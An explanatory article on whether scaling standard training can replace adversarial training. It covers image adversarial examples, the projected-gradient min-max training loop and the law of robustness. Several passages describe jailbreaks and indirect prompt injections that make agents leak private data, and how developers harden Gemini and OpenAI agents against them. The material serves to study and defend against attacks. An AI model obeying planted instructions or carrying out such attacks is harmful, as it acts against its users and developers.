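# Whether Adversarial Training Can Be Replaced by Scaling Up Standard Learning

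## What adversarial training is and what replacing it with scale would mean

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model reliable on inputs chosen to make it fail. The developer searches for such inputs, trains the model to answer them correctly, and then searches again, because the retrained model fails on other inputs. Researchers first tried it on image classifiers around 2014, and AI companies now apply it to the language models behind chatbots and software agents. Standard training lowers the model's average error on ordinary data, without searching for failures. It has produced far more capable models over the past decade, and much of the gain came from scaling up parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), training data and computation. Some researchers expect scale to make models reliable under attack as well, which would make adversarial training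 a stopgap. Others think no amount of standard training can replace a search for failures.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has chosen or altered so that a model gets it wrong, though a competent judge would not. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixels of a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and the classifier GoogLeNet gave the picture a different label. Robustness is how well a model behaves on the worst inputs an attacker can find, and a model can perform very well on average and have no robustness at all. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report that a conventionally trained network correctly labels 94.78% of ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour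 images in ten classes, but 0% when an attacker may adjust the pixels slightly.

### The two objectives

Standard training looks for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, x is an input, y is the correct answer, and 𝒟 is the source of ordinary examples. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and 𝔼 is the average over examples. An input that 𝒟 almost never produces has almost no weight in this average, however badly the model handles it.

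Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a maximum inside the average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The new symbols are δ, a change to the input, and 𝒮, the set of changes the attacker may make. For CIFAR-10, the attacker may usually change every pixel value by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps, or 8/255 if brightness runs from 0 to 1. Reading the formula from the inside out, the attacker picks the most damaging change to each example, and the developer then picks the parameters that minimize the average damage.

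If the developer could drive that quantity to nearly zero, practically no change in 𝒮 would fool the model. Testing the model against a list of attacks can't guarantee this, even if every attack fails. But the guarantee covers only changes in 𝒮. Training against small shifts of every pixel gives only limited protection against other kinds of change, such as a large change to a few pixels.

### How invisible changes add up

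Goodfellow and colleagues used a simple model to explain why the average and the worst case are so far apart. The model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose a positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog". A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel, so the model takes 3,072 numbers as input. Suppose also that every weight has size 0.01, with some positive and some negative.

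The attacker now shifts each input by 8/255, or about 0.031, upward where its weight is positive and downward where it is negative. Each shift changes the score by only 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.0003. But all 3,072 shifts push the score in the same direction, so together they raise it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If ordinary dog images score around −0.5, the classifier now labels them as cats, even though no single input has visibly changed. In general, the score moves by ε × m × n, where ε is the size of the shift, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs.

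Random noise of the same size has much less effect. If a coin flip decides the direction of each shift, the shifts mostly cancel and the score typically changes by about 0.017, some 55 times less. A developer who tests this model with noise will therefore conclude that it is very stable. Training on noise fails for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. Their ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits, and networks trained with random noise misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. With adversarial training, the error fell to 17.9%.

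Deep networks are not linear, so the linear example only partly applies to them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network's output is less linear along the attack direction than along a random one, which contradicts the view that excess linearity is the whole cause of adversarial examples. The arithmetic still explains how thousands of negligible changes to an input can add up to a large change in the output.

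### The training loop

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it with an attack. For images the usual choice is projected gradient descent, which repeats one small step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, α sets how far to move, and the projection Π pulls any value that has strayed too far back inside the permitted range. (The attack climbs the loss; the word "descent" survives because climbing the loss is descending its negative.) On CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues ran the loop like this:

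1. Take a batch of training images and start each one at a random point within 8 brightness steps of the original.
2. Attack the current model with seven steps of size 2, clipping back to the limit of 8 each time.
3. Update the parameters on the altered images, paired with the original correct labels.
4. Take the next batch and attack the model as it now stands.

Seven attack steps add seven gradient computations to every update, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual. People want to replace adversarial training partly for this reason and partly because it lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The paper's wide network reached 95.2% with standard training, but only 87.3% with adversarial training.

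Step 3 needs justification because the worst change shifts whenever the parameters do. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient taken at the worst input is a valid direction for improving the whole min-max objective. Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, and the attack finds only an approximate worst case, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

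Adversarial training depends heavily on the strength of the attack used. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network against an attack that takes a single large step instead of several small ones, the network overfitted to the narrow set of images this attack produces and had no robustness to the multi-step version.

Attacks on text require a different search, because a word can't be shifted by 8/255 as a pixel can. The set 𝒮 becomes all the wordings the attacker can place in some part of the model's input. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) trained language models to classify text, for example as spam or not, and used an attack algorithm to append a short string to each example. In every round, they optimised 200 new attacked examples against the current model, added them to a pool, and then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from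 the pool and from clean data. Including clean data helps prevent the model from becoming worse at classifying ordinary text as it learns to handle attacks.

Chatbots and agents face two main kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in the text a model reads to make the model act against its user or developer. The injection is direct if someone types it in the chat and indirect if it is placed in outside content such as an email. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 against the indirect kind. The team wrote varied conversations in which the model uses tools and holds private data, then used automated attacks to search for planted instructions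 that made the model leak the data. For each successful attack, the team ran the model with an explicit warning in its prompt, kept only the answers that ignored the attacker and did what the user had asked, and trained the model to imitate them.

Reinforcement learning removes that last step. The model acts, a grader scores the outcome, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up built at OpenAI in which the attacker is also a model in training. The defending model is rewarded for both resisting the attack and finishing its original task. Without the second condition, it could protect itself from malicious emails by refusing to read any email. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that the company also runs the loop on a released product, the browsing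 agent in ChatGPT Atlas. An automated attacker looks for injections that work, and the company trains a new version of the agent that prioritises resisting those, releases it, and resumes the search.

### Reading a robustness figure

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states what an attacker may change and know, what resources are available for the attack, and what counts as success. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, a claim is either impossible to refute or trivially false. For example, an attacker who may replace the whole image can produce any label. In a modern threat model from Wallace and colleagues, the attacker may alter a single tool response, such as one search result, or a few unprivileged files. The attacker typically sees the user's latest message, may try the attack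 on the defending model a limited number of times, and succeeds if the agent does something specific, such as sending out simulated private data.

For classifiers, the usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. Finding the true figure would require checking every permitted change to each input, which is impossible when each of 3,072 numbers can take 17 values. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound, and better attacks lower it. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 50.0% against the seven-step attack and 45.8% when the attack ran for twenty steps.

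Work on language models mostly reports the attack success rate, but studies calculate it differently. Howe and colleagues count the examples that a classifier got right before the attack and wrong after it. Shi and colleagues measure the share of unseen conversations in which the single best planted instruction extracts the private data. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues count a case as broken if at least one of several attempts works. The choice of method can change the result greatly. If each attempt succeeds 5% of the time, independently of the others, ten attempts break about 40% of cases. Comparing figures across studies without checking how each was calculated is therefore a mistake.

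The attack must also be adaptive, meaning designed or optimised against the particular defence under test. Shi and colleagues' tests on Gemini show how much this matters. Planted instructions optimised against Gemini 2.0 worked 92% of the time on that model, but only 18% of the time on the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5. The researchers then optimised new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself. In a scenario with calendar invitations, a tool left out of the adversarial training, the best attack succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 100% on Gemini 2.0. In an email scenario, the success rate was substantially lower on Gemini 2.5, at 53.6% compared with 99.8% on Gemini 2.0.

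A failed adaptive attack is only limited evidence that a defence works. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a single working attack refutes a defence, so the defender has to show that none exists. They examined nine published defences and found that seven spoiled the gradient that attacks follow but left the damaging inputs in place. Using other search methods, they broke six of the seven completely and the last one partly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen more defences, even though the designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own.

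A large model that withstands an attack tuned on a small one may be robust, or its adversarial examples may just be harder to find, and researchers can't tell which until someone builds a better attack.

### Three claims about scale

"Scale will fix robustness" can mean three things. Only two of them would let developers stop searching for attacks.

One claim is that standard training alone produces robust models once they are large enough or have seen enough data. Evidence for this would be a series of models, trained without attacks, whose robust accuracy approaches their ordinary accuracy as they grow. The trend would have to hold under adaptive attacks, and when attackers' budgets grow too. Released chatbots are poor evidence because their developers usually include attacks in training. OpenAI, for example, has used attacks from GPT-Red's precursors in training every production model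 since GPT-5.2, so we can't tell how much of its newer models' better resistance comes from size. Better evidence comes from Shi and colleagues, who tested successive Gemini versions from early 2024 and found that general ability rose dramatically without a similar rise in resistance to indirect prompt injection. Resistance sometimes fell, since a model that follows instructions better can also follow the attacker's instructions better. This result covers only one model family and one type of attack, but it counts against the claim.

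A more modest claim is that scale makes adversarial training more efficient or more effective. To test it, one fixes the training procedure, varies the size of the model, and checks whether larger models need fewer attacked examples or end up more robust. Mądry and colleagues found early evidence for this. Very small networks trained against the multi-step attack learned nothing useful and gave every image the same label, while larger ones did not fail in this way. Whether larger models are more efficient, however, depends on what is measured. Howe and colleagues found that larger language models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training but more total computation to reach the same robustness. If the claim is true, it is an argument for doing adversarial training on large models rather than dropping it.

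The remaining claim is that ordinary data, at sufficient scale, contains enough attacks to replace adversarial training. This looks unlikely for images. Goodfellow and colleagues stressed that adversarial examples expose a model's flaws with inputs that hardly ever occur naturally, and a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs will be missing from most samples. The claim is more plausible for text, since people publish jailbreaks and write about prompt injection, and a large enough crawl of the web will pick some of it up. But those attacks worked on earlier models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on a fixed collection of attacks tends to fail against new ones, and that only searching for attacks inside the training loop has given meaningful robustness. Wallace and colleagues likewise warn that models quickly overfit to limited sets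 of attacks.

A fair test would train two otherwise identical models, one on a full corpus and one on the same corpus with the attack text removed, and then attack both with methods that appear in neither corpus. The claim predicts that the first model will have a clear advantage, which grows with the size of the corpus. The claim also needs a strict reading of "ordinary". A company that collects its users' attacks, picks out those that beat the current model and repeatedly trains on them is doing adversarial training, with its users finding the attacks. Data can replace adversarial training only if nobody selected the attacks in it for beating the model.

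## The arguments for and against expecting robustness from scale

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that AI systems would not easily outmanoeuvre people who have AI tools of their own. In the comments on it in late November 2022, Barak remarked that even powerful game-playing programs lose to simple strategies designed against them, and that the problem "does not simply go away on its own with scale". A commenter replied, "I don't think we know that." The commenter was apparently the essayist Gwern Branwen, since the commenter linked to pages on gwern.net and another participant mentioned "gwern's claim".

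### The case for scale

Together with a point from one of Branwen's later essays, the reply amounts to this argument:

1. More parameters, data and computation have solved many problems that resisted years of specialised research.
2. Defences for small networks keep failing, usually within a year or two, which may mean that small networks can't be robust at all.
3. People see reliably although nobody trains them on adversarial examples.
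4. So large enough models will probably become robust without adversarial training.

Scale has already made models more robust in some ways. *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision* credits it with closing most of the gap between people and image models on noisy pictures and on recognising unfamiliar ones. Branwen added that GPT-3 had much milder adversarial examples than its smaller predecessor, GPT-2. But a decade of scaling has not solved the problem of adversarial examples. Branwen's essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) notes that they are as powerful as ever against standard models, although almost no other problem from the deep learning of 2013 and 2014 remains.

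Adversarial robustness may not improve with scale in the way that accuracy on a benchmark of photographs does. The benchmark stays the same while models improve, so progress accumulates, but attackers can also use more computation. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk from October 2024, Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI reported that the success rate of attacks on language models rose very predictably as the attacker used more computation.

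Barak replied to Branwen that natural and adversarial distribution shifts differ. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. A natural shift can come from a new kind of camera, while an attacker chooses an adversarial shift to make the model fail. Barak pointed to plots comparing many image classifiers' accuracy on ordinary test images with their accuracy on shifted ones. Under natural shifts, classifiers trained on more data do better than their ordinary accuracy would predict. Two versions of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned images from the web, correctly classified about 53% and 55% of the shifted images, compared with roughly 60% and 63% of the ordinary ones. Under adversarial shifts, the classifiers trained on more data mostly do worse than predicted, while adversarially trained ones do far better.

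These plots are good evidence against relying on more data. They are weaker evidence about adding parameters, because Barak assumed that a bigger model and a bigger dataset have similar effects. Branwen was thinking specifically of parameters and of the law of robustness, a theorem that relates a network's smoothness to its size.

Barak also rejected the inference from broken defences, and he seems clearly right. Defences for small networks will fail if small networks can't be robust, but they will also fail if standard training leaves networks of every size fragile, so we can't tell from these failures which is true. The failure of Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks does suggest a minimum size. But the larger networks that succeeded also had adversarial training, so these results show that size is needed but not that it is enough.

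By 2024 Branwen was no longer counting on scaling, as developers practise it, to make networks robust. The *Catapulting* essay, whose central proposal he rates "unlikely", says adversarial examples get weaker with more parameters "but not necessarily with regular compute-optimal scaling". Compute-optimal scaling increases parameters and data together to get the best average performance from a given amount of computation. His explanation is that a network separates its classes with many straight pieces where the true boundary curves, so a small nudge near almost any piece can push an input across the boundary. On this account, adversarial training fixes a few of these places and leaves many others. More parameters allow more and shorter pieces, which follow the curve better.

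The essay estimates that models for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, are at least 100 times too small, and that a model like GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, might need 100 trillion. Training a model that large in the usual way would take more data than plausibly exists. Branwen therefore proposes training enormous models on small, carefully filtered datasets, with learning rates high enough to push the model out of solutions based on memorisation. If that works, it would support one kind of scaling, but it gives little reason to expect robustness from a larger version of an ordinary model.

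### Does human vision show that it can be done?

If humans are robust without ever having had adversarial training, they prove that such robustness is possible. Branwen's essay describes people as largely immune to adversarial examples, but experiments over the past decade suggest that this claim needs qualification.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, built perturbations that transfer between networks, adapted them to the early stages of human vision, and tested them on people. The conference version has a narrower title, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. Participants saw the images only briefly, which gave them less information than a longer look would, so the study left open whether the perturbations affect ordinary viewing.

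Other studies tested whether people can predict how a machine will label a strange image. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that they can, for images ranging from television static to 3D objects. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found only weak agreement between people and machines. That agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on colour and similar cues, helped by the short list of possible answers, and it fell to near chance when the researchers controlled for these factors. Either way, most of these images look odd to anyone, so they aren't a good test of perturbations that people would normally overlook.

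Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) ran that test in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. In their first experiment, 38 people saw each picture briefly and chose between two labels. The perturbation changed pixel values by up to 32 of 255 brightness steps, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. People chose the attacker's label somewhere between 4 and 9 percentage points more often than when the same perturbation was upside down.

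The next three experiments removed the time limit and used changes of only 2 to 16 steps, with nearly 400 participants in each. In one of them, people saw two versions of the same picture, such as an omelette, and chose which was more like a cat. The researchers had perturbed one version towards "cat" and the other towards a different class. People tended to choose the version perturbed towards "cat". At 2 steps they did so 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A network not used to design the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. When people had to classify a single picture instead, they made few mistakes even at 16 steps.

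Small perturbations do sway people, but they very rarely change what people think they are looking at, so most of the argument from human vision still holds. I think a more serious problem with it is that nobody has attacked human vision the way researchers attack networks.

The perturbations in these studies were made using neural networks and transferred to people. To break a network, an attacker follows that network's own gradient, but no one can compute the gradient of a brain. Shi and colleagues' tests on Gemini 2.5 showed that attacks borrowed from another model can make a system look much more robust than it is. In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on both perception studies, worries about video, audio and text generated live for one particular brain, and says he "wouldn't stand a chance". Both his worry and the claim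 that people would withstand such an attack are speculation.

Human vision may also have had adversarial training. Camouflaged animals have been exploiting the errors of other animals' eyes for hundreds of millions of years, and evolution has been correcting those errors. But natural camouflage doesn't work pixel by pixel, so this can't fully explain the robustness of human vision.

Veerabadran and colleagues list four differences that may explain why people do better than networks. People learn from much richer data, use vision for many purposes besides naming things, represent objects and depth explicitly, and have many feedback connections in their brains. The paper cites evidence that each of these helps networks too, including two studies in which larger training sets improved robustness. Only the data has much to do with scale, and even a billion more captioned photographs would not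 be as rich as what a child learns from. If people are robust, then robustness is possible without training on gradient attacks, but developers' current approach may not achieve it.

Adversarial training doesn't produce human-like vision either. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared four leading adversarially robust classifiers with 60 people who chose between two categories for each image. The classifiers predicted individual choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance, while the other participants' majority choice predicted them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. On images designed to make other pairs of models disagree, the robust classifiers did better than chance but still worse than the human majority.

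Perfect robust accuracy may be the wrong target on small images. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that some changes within the usual limit of 8/255 fooled a model on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, and also changed what people saw. Such an image isn't an adversarial example, because a competent judge would make the same "mistake". The note gives no count beyond "not infrequently", so it's unclear how much this matters.

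### The case for searching

The argument for adversarial training rests on how seldom random data exposes a rare failure:

1. Standard training mainly corrects failures that show up in its data.
2. Some failures are too rare to show up there.
3. A widely used model will run into them anyway, and attackers will go looking for them.
4. So the developer has to look for them first.

Suppose a model fails on one input in a million. The chance that a random sample of 100,000 inputs contains at least one failure is

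$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000}\approx 1-e^{-0.1}\approx 0.095$$

or about 10%. Nine times out of ten, the developer sees a perfect score. If people then use the model a billion times, it fails about 1,000 times. Even a developer who tests three million random inputs without a single failure can only be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million.

That calculation assumes that nobody is trying to make the model fail. An attacker guessing at random would need around 700,000 attempts for an even chance of success, but attackers don't have to guess. In the linear cat-and-dog example, random noise of the permitted size has less than a one in $10^{179}$ chance of making the model classify a typical dog as a cat, yet an attacker who knows the weights can find a change of that size that does so in a single step.

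A network can also fail on ordinary inputs without tests revealing it. As *Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts, Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3. After a million training examples, it made no errors on 10 million new ones. But its decision boundary was wrong along most of its axes, so it would misclassify some points on both spheres.

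A little algebra explains how this can happen. The network's boundary was an ellipsoid, which we can write as a rule that calls a point "inner" if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i x_i^2 < 1$$

where the $x_i$ are the point's coordinates and the $a_i$ are numbers the network has learned. To get every point right, each $a_i$ must lie between about 0.59 (which is 1/1.3²) and 1. But a random point in a space with many dimensions has its length spread over all the coordinates, so the sum comes out close to the average of the $a_i$ times the radius squared. Random data therefore tests little more than the average. If the average is 0.8, typical inner points score about 0.8 and typical outer points about 1.35, and the network gets them all right. Now suppose one $a_i$ is 1.2. The inner point lying exactly along that axis scores 1.2, and the network calls it "outer". Random sampling practically never produces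 that point.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has long argued for deliberately searching for failures. In a 2016 essay he proposed that developers use red teams, groups that look for situations in which a system would fail badly. In 2021 he explained why he was excited about a project at the non-profit Redwood Research to train a classifier that almost never misses a description of someone getting injured. He had proposed the project and sat on Redwood's board. He called adversarial training or evaluation a key ingredient of alignment, whether developers follow a principled plan or just improvise.

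His reason is that recognising when someone has been hurt is extremely easy. A model hardly needs to learn anything new about the world to do it, but getting it to do so every time is difficult. If a model already has the knowledge it needs and still fails on rare inputs, giving it more knowledge by scaling it up may not help much.

Christiano's "or evaluation" also matters. He thought developers might sometimes prefer not to train on the failures they find, because the model could overfit to them, but he was sure developers should want to see those failures. This seems right, and it limits what scale could replace. Even if a very large model became robust through standard training alone, its developer would still have to attack it to find out.

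### What a search can miss

The arithmetic above is less decisive than it looks, because training can remove a failure without including an example of it. In the two-spheres problem, if all the $a_i$ are required to be equal, the network has only one number to learn. A handful of examples will determine it, and every failure disappears, including those too rare for anyone to sample. Good generalisation routinely removes unseen failures in this way. Barak himself acknowledged that more varied training data deals with some kinds of attack automatically.

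The main question is whether scale brings about the right kind of generalisation. In the example, restricting the network helped, and a larger network has fewer restrictions. The original network could already represent a perfect sphere, but training did not push it towards one because its errors on random data had vanished long before. Proponents of scale expect larger models to tend to learn simple and correct solutions when many solutions fit the data equally well. That may be true for some tasks, but it has to be shown by attacking the models.

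The search finds only the failures that the searcher can reach. A developer who can't recognise a bad answer won't notice having found one. The machine-learning researcher Alex Ray has made a broader criticism. He considers adversarial training mainly a way to make models more capable. As he describes it, the team sees some predictable errors, trains on them, and gets a better product. Once the team has fixed the problems it can see, only those it can't see remain. He also tentatively conjectured that training against one kind of attack may make models more vulnerable to others, since such defences protect poorly against attacks they weren't trained on.

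Ray's worry about invisible problems is a good reason not to treat a passed test as proof of safety. His claim that adversarial training makes models more capable fits some cases better than others. An agent that ignores planted instructions is more useful, but adversarial training made Mądry and colleagues' image classifier less accurate on ordinary images. If Ray is right, companies have a commercial reason to keep using adversarial training, which makes scale less likely to replace it. He conceded that a strong enough adversary with a wide enough range of attacks might eventually produce a model that nobody can exploit.

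### Whether robustness will arrive in time

Most of this debate is about what happens eventually. In his talk, Gleave asked the more practical question of whether the first models that can cause serious, large-scale harm will still be vulnerable to relatively simple jailbreaks. He didn't think the answer was obvious. Researchers had written some 10,000 papers on adversarial examples without solving the problem, but computation and data had solved other problems that were just as old.

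On this view, robustness has to improve faster with scale than dangerous capability does. Gleave described the effect of size alone as noisy and weak. In one of the better cases, spam detection, the attack success rate fell from about 90% to 10% as models grew roughly a thousandfold, to 12 billion parameters. If the odds of a successful attack kept falling at the same rate and attackers never increased their budgets, getting from 10% to 0.1% would take a model about 1,600 times larger still, with some 20 trillion parameters. Both assumptions are generous. Gleave pointed out that larger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable to exploit, so attackers have reason to spend more on them.

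He also expected enough adversarial training to defeat attacks that add strings of odd characters to a prompt. But he thought jailbreaks that work more like social engineering, for instance by getting the model to adopt a persona, might become more effective as models get more capable. He advised the leading developers to consider adversarial training now. It was much more efficient than increasing model size alone, although defenders still had to use orders of magnitude more computation than attackers.

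## What the theorems say about size, data and robustness

Gleave's extrapolation assumes that a measured trend will continue. Theorems can settle some questions that no trend can, such as whether any learning method could produce a robust model from a given amount of data, but they apply to simplified data and often to very small networks.

### Fewer ordinary errors

Scale might bring robustness simply by making models more accurate, since an accurate model leaves an attacker fewer mistakes to find. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved a limit on how much this can help in the two-spheres problem. Suppose a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in d dimensions. Then the average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest misclassified one is at most about

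$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where Φ⁻¹(1−μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a share μ of a bell curve remains. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of 0.10. Two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart, so a typical input has an error very close by.

The proof uses the arrangement of errors that keeps them as far as possible from everything else, which is a single cap around one pole. But nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, so even a cap covering only 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator and is near almost every point.

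Better accuracy therefore helps, but slowly. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million raises the limit only from 0.10 to 0.21. To get rid of nearby errors entirely, the model has to make no errors, and in one case more data achieved this. The ellipsoid network had learned a warped boundary from a million training examples, but when Gilmer and colleagues trained it on 50 million, it learned a boundary with no errors anywhere, without adversarial training. An ordinary network trained on just as many examples made no mistakes on 20 million test points, yet an attack found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18. The ellipsoid network had the advantage of a form that suited the problem.

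On real images, ordinary errors explain only part of the fragility. Gilmer and colleagues trained a standard network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It misclassified 0.7% of the digits, and the nearest error was 1.3 away on average. The team then constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits but was 6.59 away on average. Real networks could therefore be several times more robust without becoming more accurate, and adversarial training has already moved some of them in that direction.

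### The law of robustness

Branwen's hopes for larger networks drew on a theorem that Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. It concerns the Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope of a function anywhere:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)=\sup_{x\neq x'}\frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

If a classifier gives an image a score of 1 and changes its answer when the score falls below 0, an attacker has to move the image by at least 1/Lip(f). A small Lipschitz constant therefore guarantees robustness. The theorem states that if a network with p parameters fits n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise should allow, then, up to logarithmic factors,

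$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

A network with about as many parameters as training examples can fit the data, but it must have a slope of about √d somewhere, where d is the input dimension. Fitting n examples smoothly takes about nd parameters.

The theorem assumes that some of the labels' variation is pure noise, that the parameters aren't astronomically large, and that the data satisfies isoperimetry. Isoperimetry means that any function without steep slopes takes nearly the same value on almost all of the data, as happens with high-dimensional bell curves and spheres. The proof then goes roughly as follows:

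1. Take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L, and give the n examples random labels of +1 or −1.
2. The function is nearly constant on the data, so it seldom gets both kinds of label right. The chance that it fits all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, ignoring logarithmic factors.
4. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is negligible unless L² is at least about nd/p.

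MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. A network with 60,000 parameters would have a slope of at least 28, and one with 3 million a slope of at least 4. But Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks already classified about 90% of attacked digits correctly at around 200,000 parameters. Bubeck and Sellke respond that images of digits vary in far fewer than 784 ways. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the required number of parameters falls to between 1 and 10 million. That is still more than 200,000, and they call the comparison highly speculative.

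Bubeck and Sellke estimate that good robust models for ImageNet need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained networks at the time had between 100 million and 1 billion, so perhaps they were too small. Branwen's later figure of "at least 100 times" is similar. But the estimate depends heavily on the effective dimension, which Bubeck and Sellke take to be in the thousands, though they also cite a study that puts it at about 40. With 14 million images, the lower value would reduce the requirement to 560 million parameters, which some networks of the time already had.

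### Why size isn't enough

The law rules out smooth small networks but doesn't guarantee that large ones are smooth. Even a smooth function that fits the data may have learned nothing that applies to new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke use such a function to show that about nd parameters can suffice. It places a smooth bump on every training example, with a height equal to the label. This fits the data perfectly without steep slopes, but in high dimensions a new input almost always lies too far from every bump, so the function returns zero.

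In *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, Peter (2026) cites a more realistic case. Bombari and colleagues analysed random-feature models, in which training adjusts only the last layer and the earlier layers stay random. They found that these models remain fragile at every size, while another type becomes robust once it has about nd parameters.

The law also does not prove that small networks are easy to attack. The Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere, which may occur far from any real input. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data with an exponentially small average squared slope. The constant is also a flawed measure of robustness for classifiers, because multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 makes the constant 100 times larger without changing any of the network's decisions.

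Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, avoided both problems by using the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the classifier changes its answer. They proved that if a classifier fits noisy data too closely, it can keep this distance large only with about nd parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the distance increased as networks got wider. This is mildly encouraging for scale, but the theorem again gives only an upper limit on robustness and doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

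The requirement of nd parameters also depends on how the data is distributed. In some data, extreme values are more common than isoperimetry allows. Peter showed that the original law still holds for a broad class of such data if the parameters don't greatly outnumber the examples. For larger networks, the guaranteed minimum falls to about n√d, or 1.7 million for MNIST instead of 47 million. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the isoperimetry assumption and concluded that about n parameters may be enough. Their other bound applies to any number of parameters but grows only as n to the power 1/d, which is about 1.01 for MNIST, so it rules out almost nothing.

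Users need correct answers on new inputs under attack, but the law concerns only the training data and the slope. Bubeck and Sellke call the relationship between the two a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026) tried to connect them for arbitrary data in *Does Order Matter*, but their general bound has the same weak n^(1/d) scaling, so the problem remains largely open.

Under the law, adding data to a network of fixed size raises the minimum slope, because the number of training examples, n, is in the numerator. If parameters and data grow in proportion, the minimum doesn't change. This fits Branwen's caveat that compute-optimal scaling may not weaken adversarial examples, and it suggests that anyone hoping to gain robustness from size should increase parameters faster than data.

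### How much data robustness takes

Robustness may also need more data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes of inputs with d coordinates that form bell-shaped clouds around opposite centres. They chose the noise so that a single labelled example is enough to classify new inputs with at most 1% error. A classifier that withstands small shifts of every coordinate needs about √d times as many examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

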